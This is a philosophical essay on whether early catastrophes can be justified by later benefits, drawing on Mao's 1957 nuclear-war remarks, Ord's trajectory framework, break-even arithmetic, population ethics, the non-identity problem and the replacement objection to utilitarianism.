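# Judging a transition by its trajectory when early harms are said to pay off later

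## What is the argument that a catastrophe now can be repaid later?

A deferred-benefit argument is an argument that an early harm is acceptable because a larger good will follow from it. Political leaders, revolutionaries and economic planners have defended wars, uprisings and forced industrialisation this way. In the extreme case, the harm is a catastrophe that kills millions or causes decades of misery, and the good is a better civilisation enjoyed mostly by other people. Much of the relevant work comes from population ethics, the branch of ethics that compares outcomes in which different people exist.

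The Chinese leader Mao Zedong gave a very plain example in Moscow in November 1957, before delegates from sixty-eight Communist and workers' parties. Of the 2.7 billion people then alive, Mao (1957), in *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong’s Speech*, guessed that a nuclear war might kill a third, and he thought the guess too low. Losing half would not be so bad either, he said. The other half would survive, imperialism would disappear, the whole world would turn socialist, and in fifty or a hundred years the population would grow back. Mao was not proposing to start this war. He called for fifteen years of peace, and he described the war as something the other side would impose. But he did treat some 1.35 billion deaths as a loss that the later world could make good, and that step rests on five premises:

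- The harm is real.
- A larger good will follow.
- The good requires the harm.
- The good outweighs the harm.
- Those who choose the harm may impose it on those who suffer it.

Each of these can fail separately.

A trajectory is the path that the value of a civilisation takes over time. A country whose living standards fall for ten years and then climb well above their old level has a trajectory shaped like a J. In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) sort humanity's possible paths into four classes, in which civilisation stays roughly as it is, suffers a catastrophe, changes course through radical technology, or spreads into space. They leave the vertical axis of their graphs unlabelled because there are several ways to measure a civilisation and the choice depends partly on ethics. The decades after Mao's war would be a dead zone, a stretch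 of a trajectory in which a civilisation loses much or all of what is valuable before a promised recovery.

The sociologist Erik Olin Wright described a milder version of the dead zone in *Ruptural Transformation* (2009), where he asked whether most people in a rich democracy could have a material interest in an abrupt break with capitalism. He traced three possible paths for the median person's living standard. On the "socialist fantasy path", it improves at once, so there is no harm to repay. Wright thought this unrealistic, because supply chains, credit and prices would break down and many owners would withdraw their capital before the break. On the "pessimistic path", the economy collapses and stays permanently below the level it would have had under capitalism, so the harm is never repaid. On the "optimistic path", living standards fall into a "transition trough", a term Wright took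 from the political scientist Adam Przeworski, but new institutions start to work and people eventually live better than they would have under capitalism. The last two paths look much alike during the decline, so anyone living through it would struggle to tell them apart.

Mao assumed that the survivors would recover. Baum and colleagues tentatively estimate that survivors who had lost industry would have about an even chance of ever rebuilding it, because industry arose independently only once, in Britain, and people have already used up the cheapest fuels and ores.

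Whether the good requires the harm depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the harmful transition. If a fever passes two days after a patient takes a pill, the pill helped only if the fever would otherwise have lasted longer. Mao undercut his own argument in the same speech by forecasting that within fifteen years the Soviet Union would overtake the United States and China might overtake England, and by declaring that the West had already fallen behind forever. If he was right, socialism was going to win anyway, and the war could at most have brought victory sooner.

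*Reading Interrogations #8* (2008), a set of student comments from Wright's seminar with his replies, raises the same difficulty. Catherine Willis suggested that people ready to back a rupture would back gradual reform even more readily, since the trough would be less devastating. Wright answered that supporters of rupture may believe that reform can never reach the same goal, and he called this the central argument for rupture. He also pointed out that the Russian and Chinese revolutions both grew out of world wars, which changed what people could reasonably expect if no revolution came. If conditions would have worsened without a revolution, rather than continuing as normal, the trough looks shallower by comparison.

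### Weighing the good, and imposing the harm

Someone could accept that world socialism would follow the war, and could come no other way, and still deny that socialism was worth 1.35 billion lives. Whether it was depends on how one counts the harms and benefits.

Because the good is uncertain, writers on the long-term future often start from expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) gives the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300, which has an expected value of £3.

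The argument also depends on whose well-being counts. On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being, whoever has it, so adding one happy child and changing nothing else makes the world better. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, usually someone who exists whatever people choose. According to the survey article *Population Ethics*, views of this kind hold that there is no reason to add happy lives for their own sake, so the extra child does not make the world better. If the population grows back, as Mao said it would, the new people's happiness can offset the loss of the dead on the total view, but not on a person-affecting view.

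The total view gives most weight to the distant future, where most people may live. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, roughly define longtermism as the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and they have in mind effects thousands or even millions of years away. A longtermist might pay for asteroid defence today mainly for the sake of people born long after everyone now alive has died. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves and colleagues defend a strong version, on which the most important feature of an action is, in many situations, its long-run effects. They suppose a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts the billion years until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, with ten billion people in each century, and arrive at an expected 100 trillion future people, a number that makes almost any present loss look small.

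Advocates of longtermism usually ask for money, and their view should not be read as an endorsement of dead zones. The asteroid system in the same essay would cost $20 billion and cut this century's risk of an extinction-level impact from one in a million to one in two million, at an expected $400 per life saved. The essay's argument for a moral duty covers cases where the best action is much better than the alternatives and any extra personal sacrifice is comparatively small, which is different from accepting the death of half of humanity.

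The premise about imposing the harm can fail even when the rest of the argument succeeds. Mogensen notes in *Staking Our Future* that an outcome might be better than every alternative and still be one that nobody ought to bring about, because doing so would violate people's fundamental rights. Philosophers use "constraint" or "side-constraint" for a moral rule that forbids treating people in a certain way even when doing so would bring about more good. Wilkinson observes in *How to neglect the long term* that Greaves and MacAskill limit their claim about what people are required to do for the future to decisions with "no serious side-constraints". Wright was more permissive. He wrote that only the ends can justify the means, unless the means are completely innocuous. He allowed that some means might be unjustifiable whatever the end, and added that means which cannot plausibly reach their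 end have no justification at all.

In Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022), Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach ask who should sacrifice, when, and who gets to decide. They worry about people with a stake in the answer, such as investors in a harmful technology who want the public to think present harms are worth enduring. That motive is a good reason to want the forecast from someone else, though it does not make the promised benefit false.

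### Surgery, revolution and other cases

People often defend a hard transition by comparing it to an operation, and the comparison hides several differences.

A surgery patient suffers so that she herself can recover, and she normally agrees to it beforehand. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave similar examples in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), such as going to the dentist to avoid worse pain later or saving money for old age. He then asked why a society should not likewise make some people bear losses for a greater overall good. He answered that a society consists only of individuals and is not a further person who suffers and then benefits, so the individual who loses "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice". Thomas Nagel replied, in a piece reprinted in *Reading Nozick* (1981), that nobody needs to imagine a social person to weigh one individual's loss against another's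 gain. It is enough to believe, as most people do, that harm to ten people is worse than similar harm to one. Nagel's point defends this weighing, but a revolution still differs from surgery because the people who lose are not the people who gain.

Many real transitions fall between the two. A twenty-year-old who lives through a five-year trough may well end up better off, while an eighty-year-old will probably see only the loss. The longer the trough lasts, the fewer of the people who bore the losses live to benefit from the recovery, and those the transition kills get no later benefit at all.

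Another difference is whether someone uses the harm as a means or merely foresees it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates this with two bombers. One aims to kill civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, while the other attacks a military target and expects that civilians nearby will die. According to the doctrine, a reason good enough for causing a harm as a side effect may not be good enough for causing the same harm as a means. Deferred-benefit arguments tend to mix the two. In Wright's formula for a rupture, "Smash first, build later", the smashing is part of the plan, and the hunger that may come after it is a side effect. In Mao's scenario, the destruction of the imperialist states brings world socialism, and the deaths contribute nothing to that result. So by his account the deaths were a foreseen side effect, and the other side was going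 to start the war. Both facts make his position less monstrous than it first sounds, but they don't show that the outcome would be acceptable.

Finally, a prediction of recovery becomes a reason for allowing a harm only when someone has the power to prevent it. If astronomers found an asteroid that no one could deflect, predicting that humanity would recover within a century might comfort people, but it wouldn't justify anyone's decision. Mao's remark is hard to classify because he spoke as if the West would decide whether there was a war. But a leader who expects to come out well from a nuclear war may take more risks with one, and his belief can then help cause the harm it was meant to make bearable.

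### The break-even rule

When someone really does have a choice, a little arithmetic shows how much a deferred-benefit argument has to establish. Suppose a certain harm H buys a gain G with probability p, and the gain would have come anyway with probability q. Going ahead has an expected value of p × G − H. Holding back has an expected value of q × G. Going ahead is the better bet only if

(p − q) × G > H.

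If one unit is the value of one normal year, twenty years at half of normal value are a loss of 10 units, and a 10% improvement that lasts 1,000 years is a gain of 100. Let p be the probability of the improvement if the harm happens, and q the probability if it doesn't. For the expected gain to exceed the loss, p must be above 10% if the improvement could not have come any other way (q = 0), and above 18% if there was an 8% chance of getting it anyway. If the harm does not make the improvement more likely, no gain is large enough to offset the loss.

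The argument also depends on when the improvement would have come without the harm. Suppose it was certain to come anyway, 80 years later. The harm then brings a 10% improvement 80 years sooner, which is a gain of 8 units against a loss of 10, so even guaranteed success would not justify it. Mao was in roughly this position, if one believes his forecasts about steel and sputniks.

The rule treats the size of the harm as known, which favors the argument. A 1% chance that the dead zone never ends and destroys the thousand normal years that would have followed adds 10 units of expected harm. With q = 0, this doubles the required p to 20%. But if the improvement lasts a million years instead of a thousand, G rises to 100,000 units and a 0.01% chance is enough to break even, though whether anyone should act on so small a chance is disputed.

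The calculation also changes once the bad years have begun. After ten of the twenty years, 5 units of harm are in the past and 5 remain. If stopping would restore normal life at once, a government needs p − q to exceed only 5% to justify continuing. This arithmetic is correct, because no decision can undo the first ten years. But the threshold has fallen without any new evidence about the payoff, so a plan that nobody should have started can pass the test halfway through.

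All of these calculations add harms and gains on a single scale, so that a better year for someone born eight centuries from now can cancel a ruined year for someone alive today. The total view allows this, but on a person-affecting view most of G may not count. If only people already alive count, and they enjoy at most fifty years of the improvement, the gain is at most 5 units against a harm of 10. Nozick rejected this kind of addition altogether. In his view, no amount of benefit to other people outweighs the sacrifice of one person's life, so no value of p would be high enough.

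## How do you compare one whole course of history with another?

A break-even calculation compares a single harm with a single gain, but a history has many good and bad periods of different lengths. Comparing two histories requires deciding what to measure over time and how to add it up.

Baum and colleagues plot the entire period in which civilisation could continue to exist, and they include any civilisation that traces back to people alive today, even one run by engineered beings. Of their four classes of trajectory, only the catastrophe class contains dead zones. Their drawing of this class shows a line that drops and then splits into branches. Some branches go to zero. Others continue at the level of foragers, or of farmers without industry, and some of these recover. A few go on to develop radical technology or expand into space, and a deferred-benefit argument depends on civilisation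 following one of those few. The drawing has no scale, so it can't show whether the later gains would outweigh the early losses.

### The area under the curve

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord plots the value of humanity at each moment against time. The area under the curve is the total value of the future. The difference in value between two futures is the area between their curves, counted as positive where the new future's curve is higher and negative where it is lower. For a classical utilitarian, the height of the curve is all the happiness at that moment minus all the suffering, but Ord also allows it to reflect knowledge, art or equality.

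The method works only if value can be added up, at least roughly, and each part of it belongs to a particular time. The total view and some person-affecting views meet both conditions. A view that ranks histories by the average well-being of everyone who ever lives does not, because it makes the value of one more good life depend on all the other lives. Ord gives distant years the same weight as near ones. He also warns that the framework covers only value and does not account for unbreakable moral rules.

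He then describes four idealised ways in which people today could change the curve. An advancement slides the whole future curve to the left, so everything happens a little sooner. A speed-up squeezes the curve sideways, so the head start keeps growing. A gain lifts the curve by the same height everywhere. An enhancement stretches it upwards in proportion, so the high points rise more than the low ones.

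Suppose the future lasts 1,000 years and the value of a year rises steadily from 1 to 3. The average is 2 and the total is 2,000. In the table, N is the value of a year now, A is the average value of a year, E is the value of a year at the end, and T is the number of years left. The formulas are Ord's and apply to small changes with a fixed end date.

| Change | Added value | In the example |
|---|---|---|
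| Advancement by d years | (E − N) × d | 10 years sooner: +20 |
| Speed-up by a factor s | (E − A) × (1 − 1/s) × T | 1% faster: about +10 |
| Gain of g per year | g × T | 0.1 more each year: +100 |
| Enhancement by a factor k | (k − 1) × A × T | 1% better: +20 |

A dead zone is a stretch of history with no value, and the total loss depends on how the curve recovers afterwards. Suppose the first twenty years of the example are a dead zone. If the curve then returns to its old path, the loss is about 20 units. If the survivors instead resume where people left off, they stay twenty years behind the old path. With a fixed end date, they never reach its last twenty years, which were the best, so the loss is about 60 units. If the curve returns to a path 0.1 higher than the old one and stays there, the improvement adds 98 units, and the history as a whole comes out 78 units ahead.

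Defenders of a dead zone need the last case, which gets stronger as the future gets longer. The value of a gain grows with T, while the value of an advancement depends on T only in that a longer future may reach greater heights. But true gains are hard to find. A scientific discovery that someone else would have made thirty years later improves only those thirty years. Ord thinks the agricultural revolution was probably bound to happen, since it occurred independently in at least five parts of the world, and that those who started it only brought it forward. He raises the same doubt about many proposed enhancements.

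Ord restricts his analysis to small changes, but almost any catastrophe counts as small if the future is long enough. If humanity has a million years ahead at a constant level, twenty years without any value are 0.002% of the total, and an enhancement of one part in 50,000 would make up for them. The arithmetic is correct if one accepts the assumptions, but the method takes little account of what those twenty years would be like.

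### Reaching the future sooner

Sometimes people promise only that hardship now will bring forward a good future that would arrive anyway. The value of getting there sooner depends on what eventually ends humanity.

Suppose an asteroid or the dying sun will end civilisation on a fixed date. Advancing all progress by a year then means skipping a year at today's level and gaining one at the final level, which may be far better. Now suppose instead that the end follows soon after some invention that civilisation will reach at a certain stage, so it also comes a year sooner. Nothing then replaces the skipped year, and the advancement changes the total by −N × d. In the example, arriving ten years sooner lowers the total by 10 units, whereas with a fixed end date it would have raised it by 20.

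Ord explains this result for a wider audience in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He compares it to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving. The listener gets to the great songs sooner but hears one fewer good song. He lists nuclear war, exhausted resources and accumulated bureaucracy among the endings that progress could bring closer. He objects that the historical evidence for progress, however good, is about the quality of life so far and doesn't show whether progress also shortens the future. He doesn't claim that advancing progress is bad, or that endings it could bring closer are more likely than other endings.

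Whether the end date is fixed matters a lot when a harm is defended as necessary for faster progress. Suppose twenty years at half of normal value, a loss of 10 units, bring all later history forward by ten years. If the end date is fixed, the advancement gains 20 units, for a net gain of 10. If the end also comes ten years earlier, the advancement loses 10 units, for a total loss of 20. Someone who thinks that life at present is worse than nothing should still be glad to skip some of it. Ord also notes that an advancement might skip some of the danger in the missing years, which could make it worthwhile again.

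Even if humanity's end date is fixed, speeding up progress is worth little compared with improving the chance of survival. If humanity could last a million years, most of them on a high plateau, Ord estimates that a one-year advancement is about as valuable as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving the near future. So a hardship that brought everything forward by ten years would lose its whole benefit if it raised the risk of extinction by about one in 100,000. Nobody could promise that a nuclear war like the one Mao described would add less risk than that.

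### Does it matter which comes first?

On the area method, a century of misery followed by a century of plenty is as good as the reverse. Many people reject this, at least for a single life. Fletcher's *All's Well That Ends Well?* starts with the usual example, a pair of lives described by the philosopher David Velleman. One person has a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, then success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other has a blissful childhood and early triumphs, then a midlife full of disasters and a miserable old age. Velleman stipulates that the moments of the two lives add up to the same amount of well-being, but most readers still prefer the first.

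The "shape of a life" hypothesis is that the order of good and bad times can itself make a life better or worse. If it also held for histories, a history that followed a J-curve would be better than the area under the curve indicates.

How two courses of history compare depends partly on why the order of events matters. Some philosophers think that improvement is good in itself, and others that good things count for more when they come late. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, argues against both. He sees no difference in value between a weekend that starts with a party and ends with a hangover and one that starts with the hangover and ends with the party. He also imagines two people who spend their lives attached to machines that stimulate pleasure, one with the dial slowly turning up and the other with it slowly turning down. Again, the order seems not to matter. He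 thinks an upward slope is only a sign that the events of a life belong together in a valuable way, as when years of effort end in an achievement. Velleman similarly suggests that ten unhappy years of marriage are no longer simply wasted if they become the foundation of a happy one. If they end in divorce and a happy second marriage, the later happiness makes up for them but doesn't give them a purpose.

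Hedonists, who think that only pleasure and pain matter for well-being, deny that the shape of a life counts at all. *It's Not the Slope that Matters* gives Fred Feldman's version of their argument. If people notice the direction of their lives and feel better or worse for it, that feeling is already included in their total well-being. If they don't notice, it is hard to see how the direction affected them.

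The paper's own argument does not depend on hedonism. It compares two versions of Benjamin Button, the F. Scott Fitzgerald character who is born old and grows younger. One lives forwards and gets 2, 5, 10, 15 and 20 units of well-being in the five stages of life. The other gets the same amounts in reverse, so both total 52. At any moment, people want good things to lie ahead and bad things to lie behind, which is enough to explain why the forward life looks more attractive. But if a genie offered a happy person the chance to replace five past years of suffering with five years of happiness, it would be strange to refuse in order to keep well-being rising over the course of their life.

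This is a strong case against valuing improvement for its own sake. It is weaker against Dorsey's and Velleman's views, because someone whose suffering led to her life's main achievement might well refuse the genie's offer.

### From one life to a whole history

Masny's *The Shape of History* compares two possible histories of humanity. In Improvement, humanity begins in hardship and ends in flourishing, and in Decline the order is reversed. The same people could exist in both and be equally well off, only at different times. Many people feel strongly that Improvement is better, but it is hard to say why.

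Masny first shows that the feeling does not hold in every case. He borrows an example from the philosopher Johann Frick, a world in which each generation, like mayflies, dies before the next one hatches and leaves nothing behind. Later generations do better if storms and earthquakes become rarer over time, and worse if they become more common. Masny judges the two histories equally good. He thinks the same of a world where the only change is that the food slowly gets tastier or blander.

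Masny then looks for a case where order does matter. In Found Equality, an unequal society becomes equal by luckily discovering resources that help the worst-off. In Lost Equality, an equal society lets its equality decay. The periods of equality are the same length, and nobody in Found Equality struggled for equality or learned anything, but Lost Equality still seems worse. Masny concludes that the difference is whether people look after the valuable things they already have, such as traditions, languages, works of art, shared projects and relations of equality. He holds that letting these decay is bad in itself. Decline usually involves more of this neglect than Improvement, so Improvement is usually better, but not always.

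All of this rests on judgments about imaginary cases, and a reader who prefers the improving mayflies will not be convinced. But if Masny is right, his view does not support a deferred-benefit argument. He counts failures to conserve against a history but assigns no value to successful conservation or to the upward slope. If a transition wrecks institutions and ways of life on the way to something better, that loss is therefore an additional harm, even if the recovery is complete. The benefits can still outweigh it. Masny thinks the Industrial Revolution was good overall because it relieved so much poverty, although it destroyed things that people are right to regret losing.

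He also explains why Velleman's idea about redeemed suffering does not apply to history. Someone who learns from her own misfortune may come to see it as worthwhile. Later generations have learned a great deal from centuries of racial and sexual discrimination, but it would be implausible to say that their lessons cancel what the victims suffered. The person in Velleman's marriage lives through both the bad years and the good ones, but hardly anyone does in a history with a long dead zone. Later happiness might outweigh earlier deaths in some other way, but it can't do so by completing the life stories of people who are already dead.

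Shared projects might still connect the generations. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, argues that human extinction would be bad partly because it would leave important work undone. He distinguishes the value of keeping something going, as with art, from the value of getting closer to a goal, as with science and its pursuit of a systematic understanding of nature. He compares such work to a relay race lasting several lifetimes, whose early runners share in a victory they never see. Because the value lies in meaning rather than welfare, a shorter future that fulfilled humanity's cultural potential might be preferable to a longer one with more total well-being.

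On Knutzen's account, people earn a share in an achievement through appropriate participation. A farmer who starves because of someone else's plan has not participated in that way, which counts against a defender of a dead zone who says that its victims were early runners too. Knutzen is also sceptical that later people owe it to earlier ones to make their sacrifices worthwhile. He treats conflicts between valuable projects as a question of justice, which the importance of finishing one of them does not settle.

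### How large would the bonus have to be?

Suppose, despite all this, that ending well adds some value to a history beyond the value of the later good years themselves. That extra value affects whether the transition was worth the early harm only if the good years don't already outweigh it, and it must then be large enough to make up the difference.

*It's Not the Slope that Matters* reports that Joshua Glasgow, who believes that gains in well-being are good in themselves, thinks the value of a slope is probably always less than the difference between its first and last moments. Take a history of three twenty-year periods, worth 20, 10 and 22 units, and treat each period as one moment. The middle period is 10 units worse than normal life, and under this limit the bonus for the whole shape must be less than 2. Shorter periods would lower the limit further. Measuring only the climb from 10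 to 22 would allow a bonus of up to 12, but it would ignore the fall that came before. That bonus would also grow with the depth of the trough, so a planner could increase it by making the early generations worse off. Masny makes that objection to every view that values improvement as such.

Fletcher proposes that the end of a life counts for more than any other point in it. Applied to history, this would give extra weight to the last generation but not to a recovery that came in the middle.

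In Mao's war, if each of the 1.35 billion dead would otherwise have had thirty more good years, the loss is about 40 billion years of life, as much as the entire population of 1957 would live through in fifteen years. There is no accepted way to weigh a good ending against a loss of that size. In *The Narrative Calculus*, Kauppinen (2014) tries to quantify the value of a good life story for a single person, and he calls even that task "potentially quixotic". Any bonus for a good ending also could not consist of the happiness of the survivors or their descendants, because the area under the curve already includes it.

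## Can the happiness of later people make up for the deaths of earlier ones?

Most of the people who enjoy the recovery after a long dead zone would never have existed if the dead zone hadn't happened. Judging a transition by the area under the curve means counting their happiness as a full substitute for the happiness that earlier people lost. Theories of population ethics disagree about whether it is one, and two invented histories show where the theories differ.

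In History A, a generation of 8 billion people lives in each of ten centuries, and everyone has a lifetime welfare of 50. Zero marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. In History B, a transition ruins the first century, and the same first generation has a lifetime welfare of −20. Early deaths count as lower lifetime welfare. Each of the next nine centuries has 20 billion people with a lifetime welfare of 80. Except for the averages, the figures in the table are the number of people, in billions, multiplied by their lifetime welfare.

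| What counts | History A | History B | Better history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 4,000 | 14,240 | B |
| Average welfare | 50 | about 76 | B |
| Welfare above a critical level of 60 | −800 | 2,960 | B |
| Welfare of the first 8 billion people only | 400 | −160 | A |
| Lives worse than nothing only | 0 | −160 | A |

The later centuries contain 10,800 more units of welfare than they would have in A, about nineteen times the 560 units the first generation loses. On the total view, the first generation's welfare could fall to −1,300 before A became the better outcome.

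The average view ranks outcomes by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives, so adding people does not in itself make an outcome better. This does little to protect the first generation, because they are only 8 billion of the 188 billion people in History B and their misery barely lowers the average. Their welfare would have to fall to −625 before History A had the higher average.

The total and average views give different rankings when a transition leads to more people but not to better lives. If the later 20 billion had a welfare of 50 instead of 80, B's total would be 8,840, still more than twice A's, but its average would be only 47. Now suppose the ruined century leads to nine centuries with 500 billion people each, all at a welfare of 1. Their lives are barely worth living, but the total is 4,340, so this history is better than A on the total view. The philosopher Derek Parfit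 called the general result the "repugnant conclusion": for any population of very happy people, a big enough population with lives barely worth living is better.

Critical-level views avoid that result by counting only how far each life rises above some fixed level c. The value of a history is then the number of people multiplied by (average welfare − c). In the main example, a positive level doesn't protect the first generation unless c exceeds about 95, because only then is A better. In the version where later people have a welfare of 50, A is better for any c above about 45. But a high critical level has the ugly consequence that ten centuries of good lives can be worse than one century of misery. With c at 60, History A scores −800, while a history of the ruined century followed by extinction scores −640.

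Other views give extra weight to people who are badly off. If welfare below zero counted more and everything else stayed the same, A would be better only if each unit of the first generation's misery had more than 65 times the weight of a unit of later happiness. Some suffering-focused views give happiness no weight. Under the best-known of these, negative utilitarianism, the only goal is to minimise suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I’m Not a Negative Utilitarian* cites Clark Wolf, one of several academics who have defended such views, in his case "negative critical level utilitarianism".

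Negative utilitarianism is a less safe defence against dead zones than it appears in the last row of the table, because good lives contain suffering too. Suppose an ordinary life scored at 50 contains 60 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, while each person in B's first generation suffers 40 units and each later person only 1. History A then contains 800 units of suffering and History B contains 500. A negative utilitarian would therefore have to choose B, despite its early catastrophe, if the promised future came close to abolishing pain.

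### People who would not otherwise exist

No later person goes from 50 to 80 between the two histories, because the two figures belong to different people.

*Energy Policy and the Further Future* explains that who you are depends on when your parents conceived you. A month earlier or later, a different pair of cells would have produced a different child. The British miners' strike of 1974 made television close down an hour early, which changed the timing of thousands of conceptions. Parfit asks how many people could truly claim that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways. A transition that ruined a whole century would disrupt people's lives far more than the strike did. Within a few generations, History B would contain nobody who would have lived in History A.

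Parfit illustrates the non-identity problem with two cases. In one, a lazy technician fails to check a tank of nuclear waste, and two centuries later a leak kills and injures thousands of people. Parfit assumes that the same people would have lived whether or not the technician checked, so the negligence is plainly worse for them. In the other, a community picks a risky energy policy because it raises living standards for two hundred years, and a similar disaster follows. But this policy changes who meets whom and when people have children. Its victims would never have existed under a safe policy, so if their lives are worth living overall, the choice was not worse for any of them.

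Someone making a deferred-benefit argument cannot claim that staying with History A would have wronged the 180 billion later people in History B, because those people would never have existed. Their benefits also don't compensate the victims of the earlier harms, who are different people. In Parfit's version of the comparison with surgery, a surgeon scars a patient's face to save her from blindness. The patient receives both the harm and the benefit, whereas in History B they go to different people.

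Parfit rejected the principle that a choice can't be wrong if it is worse for no one, and he did not conclude that later people count for less. He tested the principle by imagining two medical programmes. One would treat pregnant women for a condition that handicaps the child they are carrying. The other would warn women with a different, temporary condition to wait two months before conceiving. Each programme would let 1,000 more children a year be born without the handicap. Cancelling the treatment would be worse for particular children, while cancelling the warnings would be worse for nobody, because the women who waited would have had different children. Parfit was inclined to judge the programmes equally worthwhile, and to think that the objection to the risky policy is just as strong as it would be if the policy had been worse for its victims.

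If Parfit is right, a planner can compare the 50 of one set of people with the 80 of another, even though no one goes from 50 to 80. This partly supports the defence of History B. But in his energy cases, people now gain and people later lose, and he argues that the later loss is a real objection. It doesn't follow that a later gain can justify ruining people alive now. The medical programmes don't show this either, since they involve equal numbers of children and no one is harmed for anyone else's benefit.

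The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* surveys attempts to keep the idea that what is bad must be bad for someone. Melinda Roberts, for example, argues that just before a choice, any particular future person has a minute chance of existing whichever option people take. A careless choice can therefore be worse for the person it produces, who had an equally small chance of existing in a better future. By this reasoning, the later people in History A, who have 50, would have a complaint, because they might just possibly have existed in B with 80. A solution to the non-identity problem may thus restore some of the support that the problem took away from the deferred-benefit argument.

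### The cost of leaving later people out

The easiest way to reject History B is to count only the people who will exist whatever anyone chooses. Their welfare is 400 in A and −160 in B, and later happiness doesn't change that. But this rule also ignores later losses. Suppose that in a History C the first generation uses up the planet's resources and has a welfare of 60 each, after which nine generations of 8 billion live at 10 each. C's total is 1,200, less than a third of A's, yet C is better than A for the first generation, by 480 to 400, and nobody born later can say that C was worse for them. So a rule that forbids making one generation suffer for later ones also allows that generation to use up the resources later ones would need. Parfit describes a similar case, which he calls Depletion.

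Many people want a rule that treats happy and miserable lives differently. Under the procreation asymmetry, it is wrong to create a child whose life will be miserable, but not wrong to decline to create one whose life will be happy. If the asymmetry holds for whole populations, it makes a long dead zone especially hard to defend. If the ruined period in History B lasted three centuries, with 8 billion people at −20 in each, the total welfare below zero would grow from 160 to 480 units. The misery of the second and third generations would count against the transition even though they owe their existence to it, and the happiness of the next seven centuries would carry no weight.

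Critics call the asymmetry inconsistent because it is hard to see why a miserable life should make the world worse if a happy one doesn't make it better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one answer is that the miserable child's loss occurs in a future where that child exists, while the happy child's loss occurs only in a future where that child never exists. This answer removes the contradiction, but it gives doubters no further reason to accept that existence should make this difference.

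The asymmetry has a more practical difficulty with large populations. Suppose 1% of each later generation in the peaceful History A, or 80 million people a century, had a welfare of −20. Their misery would total 14.4 units over nine centuries. If happy lives count for nothing, they can't offset this misery, and it would be better for humanity to stop having children after the first century. A defender of the asymmetry could let happy lives cancel miserable ones without otherwise counting in favour of a future. But she would have to explain why later happiness can cancel the misery of later people and not that of the first generation.

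Two thought experiments suggest that future happy lives have value, even though nobody would miss them if they never came about. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war. Larry Temkin imagined a pill that gives everyone alive 120 wonderful years but causes human extinction. Taking it would be better for everyone who took it, yet most people think it would be terrible.

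Bramble (2023), in *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism*, disputes the inference. He describes a utopia many thousands of years from now whose members have discovered and achieved everything they could. Content with this, they agree unanimously to have no children, and humanity ends. Bramble sees nothing to regret, although trillions of happy people will never live. He also imagines a wand that creates trillions of happy beings in a part of the universe nobody can reach, and he thinks its owner does nothing bad by putting it down. He argues that people think extinction is bad because it is deeply sad, and they mistake the sadness for badness.

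The utopia is a good example, but it differs from Parfit's war in more than one way. Its members have finished their work and chosen their ending, so Knutzen's idea that extinction leaves important projects undone explains the contrast equally well, without any claim about how sadness affects people's judgement. The wand is a cleaner test, and many people will share Bramble's reaction to it. But on the total view, refusing to wave it even once is worse than any atrocity in recorded history. Someone who can't believe that has a reason to doubt that 180 billion happy strangers are enough to make History B better.

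### Replacing everyone

If later happiness can substitute for earlier happiness, the catastrophe need not leave survivors. Suppose someone painlessly kills all 8 billion people halfway through their lives, when each has had 25 units of welfare. Each of the nine later centuries then has 8 billion new beings with a welfare of 53 each. The total is 4,016, against 4,000 for History A. Since the numbers of people are equal, the total, average and critical-level views all rank killing everyone slightly above leaving them alone. This is because the successors' lives are 6% better than those of the descendants would have been.

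The replacement objection is that traditional utilitarianism, which weighs happiness and suffering equally, would approve of killing everyone if the beings who replaced them had more total well-being. Dale Jamieson described a version of it in 1984, but it drew little attention for decades. Knutsson (2017) revived it in *The World Destruction Argument*, which the journal *Inquiry* published in 2019. Philosophers had long dismissed negative utilitarianism because it would tell anyone who could painlessly kill all sentient beings to do so, even in a near-paradise with only some mild and brief suffering left. Knutsson answers that traditional utilitarianism has equally bad implications. It would approve of killing everyone on Earth to make room for genetically modified beings, brains in vats or sentient machines with slightly more total well-being, even if the Earth were already a paradise without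 any suffering. Hendrycks (2026) makes a similar point in *Eigenism*, noting that a utilitarian AI would accept its own replacement by any system that produced slightly more well-being.

Utilitarians might reply that replacement is not so terrible. Knutsson quotes the Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö, who thinks humans should step aside if wiser and happier beings could take their place, and who pictures a starry sky in which every light is "a blissful robot". As far as Knutsson knows, Tännsjö has never defended killing anyone to get there. Any appeal the picture has does not support the killing, because if people simply had fewer children and died in old age, the first generation would keep its 50 and the robots' arrival would harm nobody.

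Knutsson finds the implications of traditional utilitarianism more objectionable. He argues that killing to prevent something worse is among the least objectionable kinds of killing, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots an attacker, and that killing to create extra happiness has no such excuse. This is persuasive for a world full of agony, but much less so for the near-paradise, where the victims are neither suffering badly nor attacking anyone. Knutsson also believes that positive well-being doesn't exist, and says he has never had an experience he would place above neutral. Readers who think they have had one will see a larger loss in the near-paradise case than he does.

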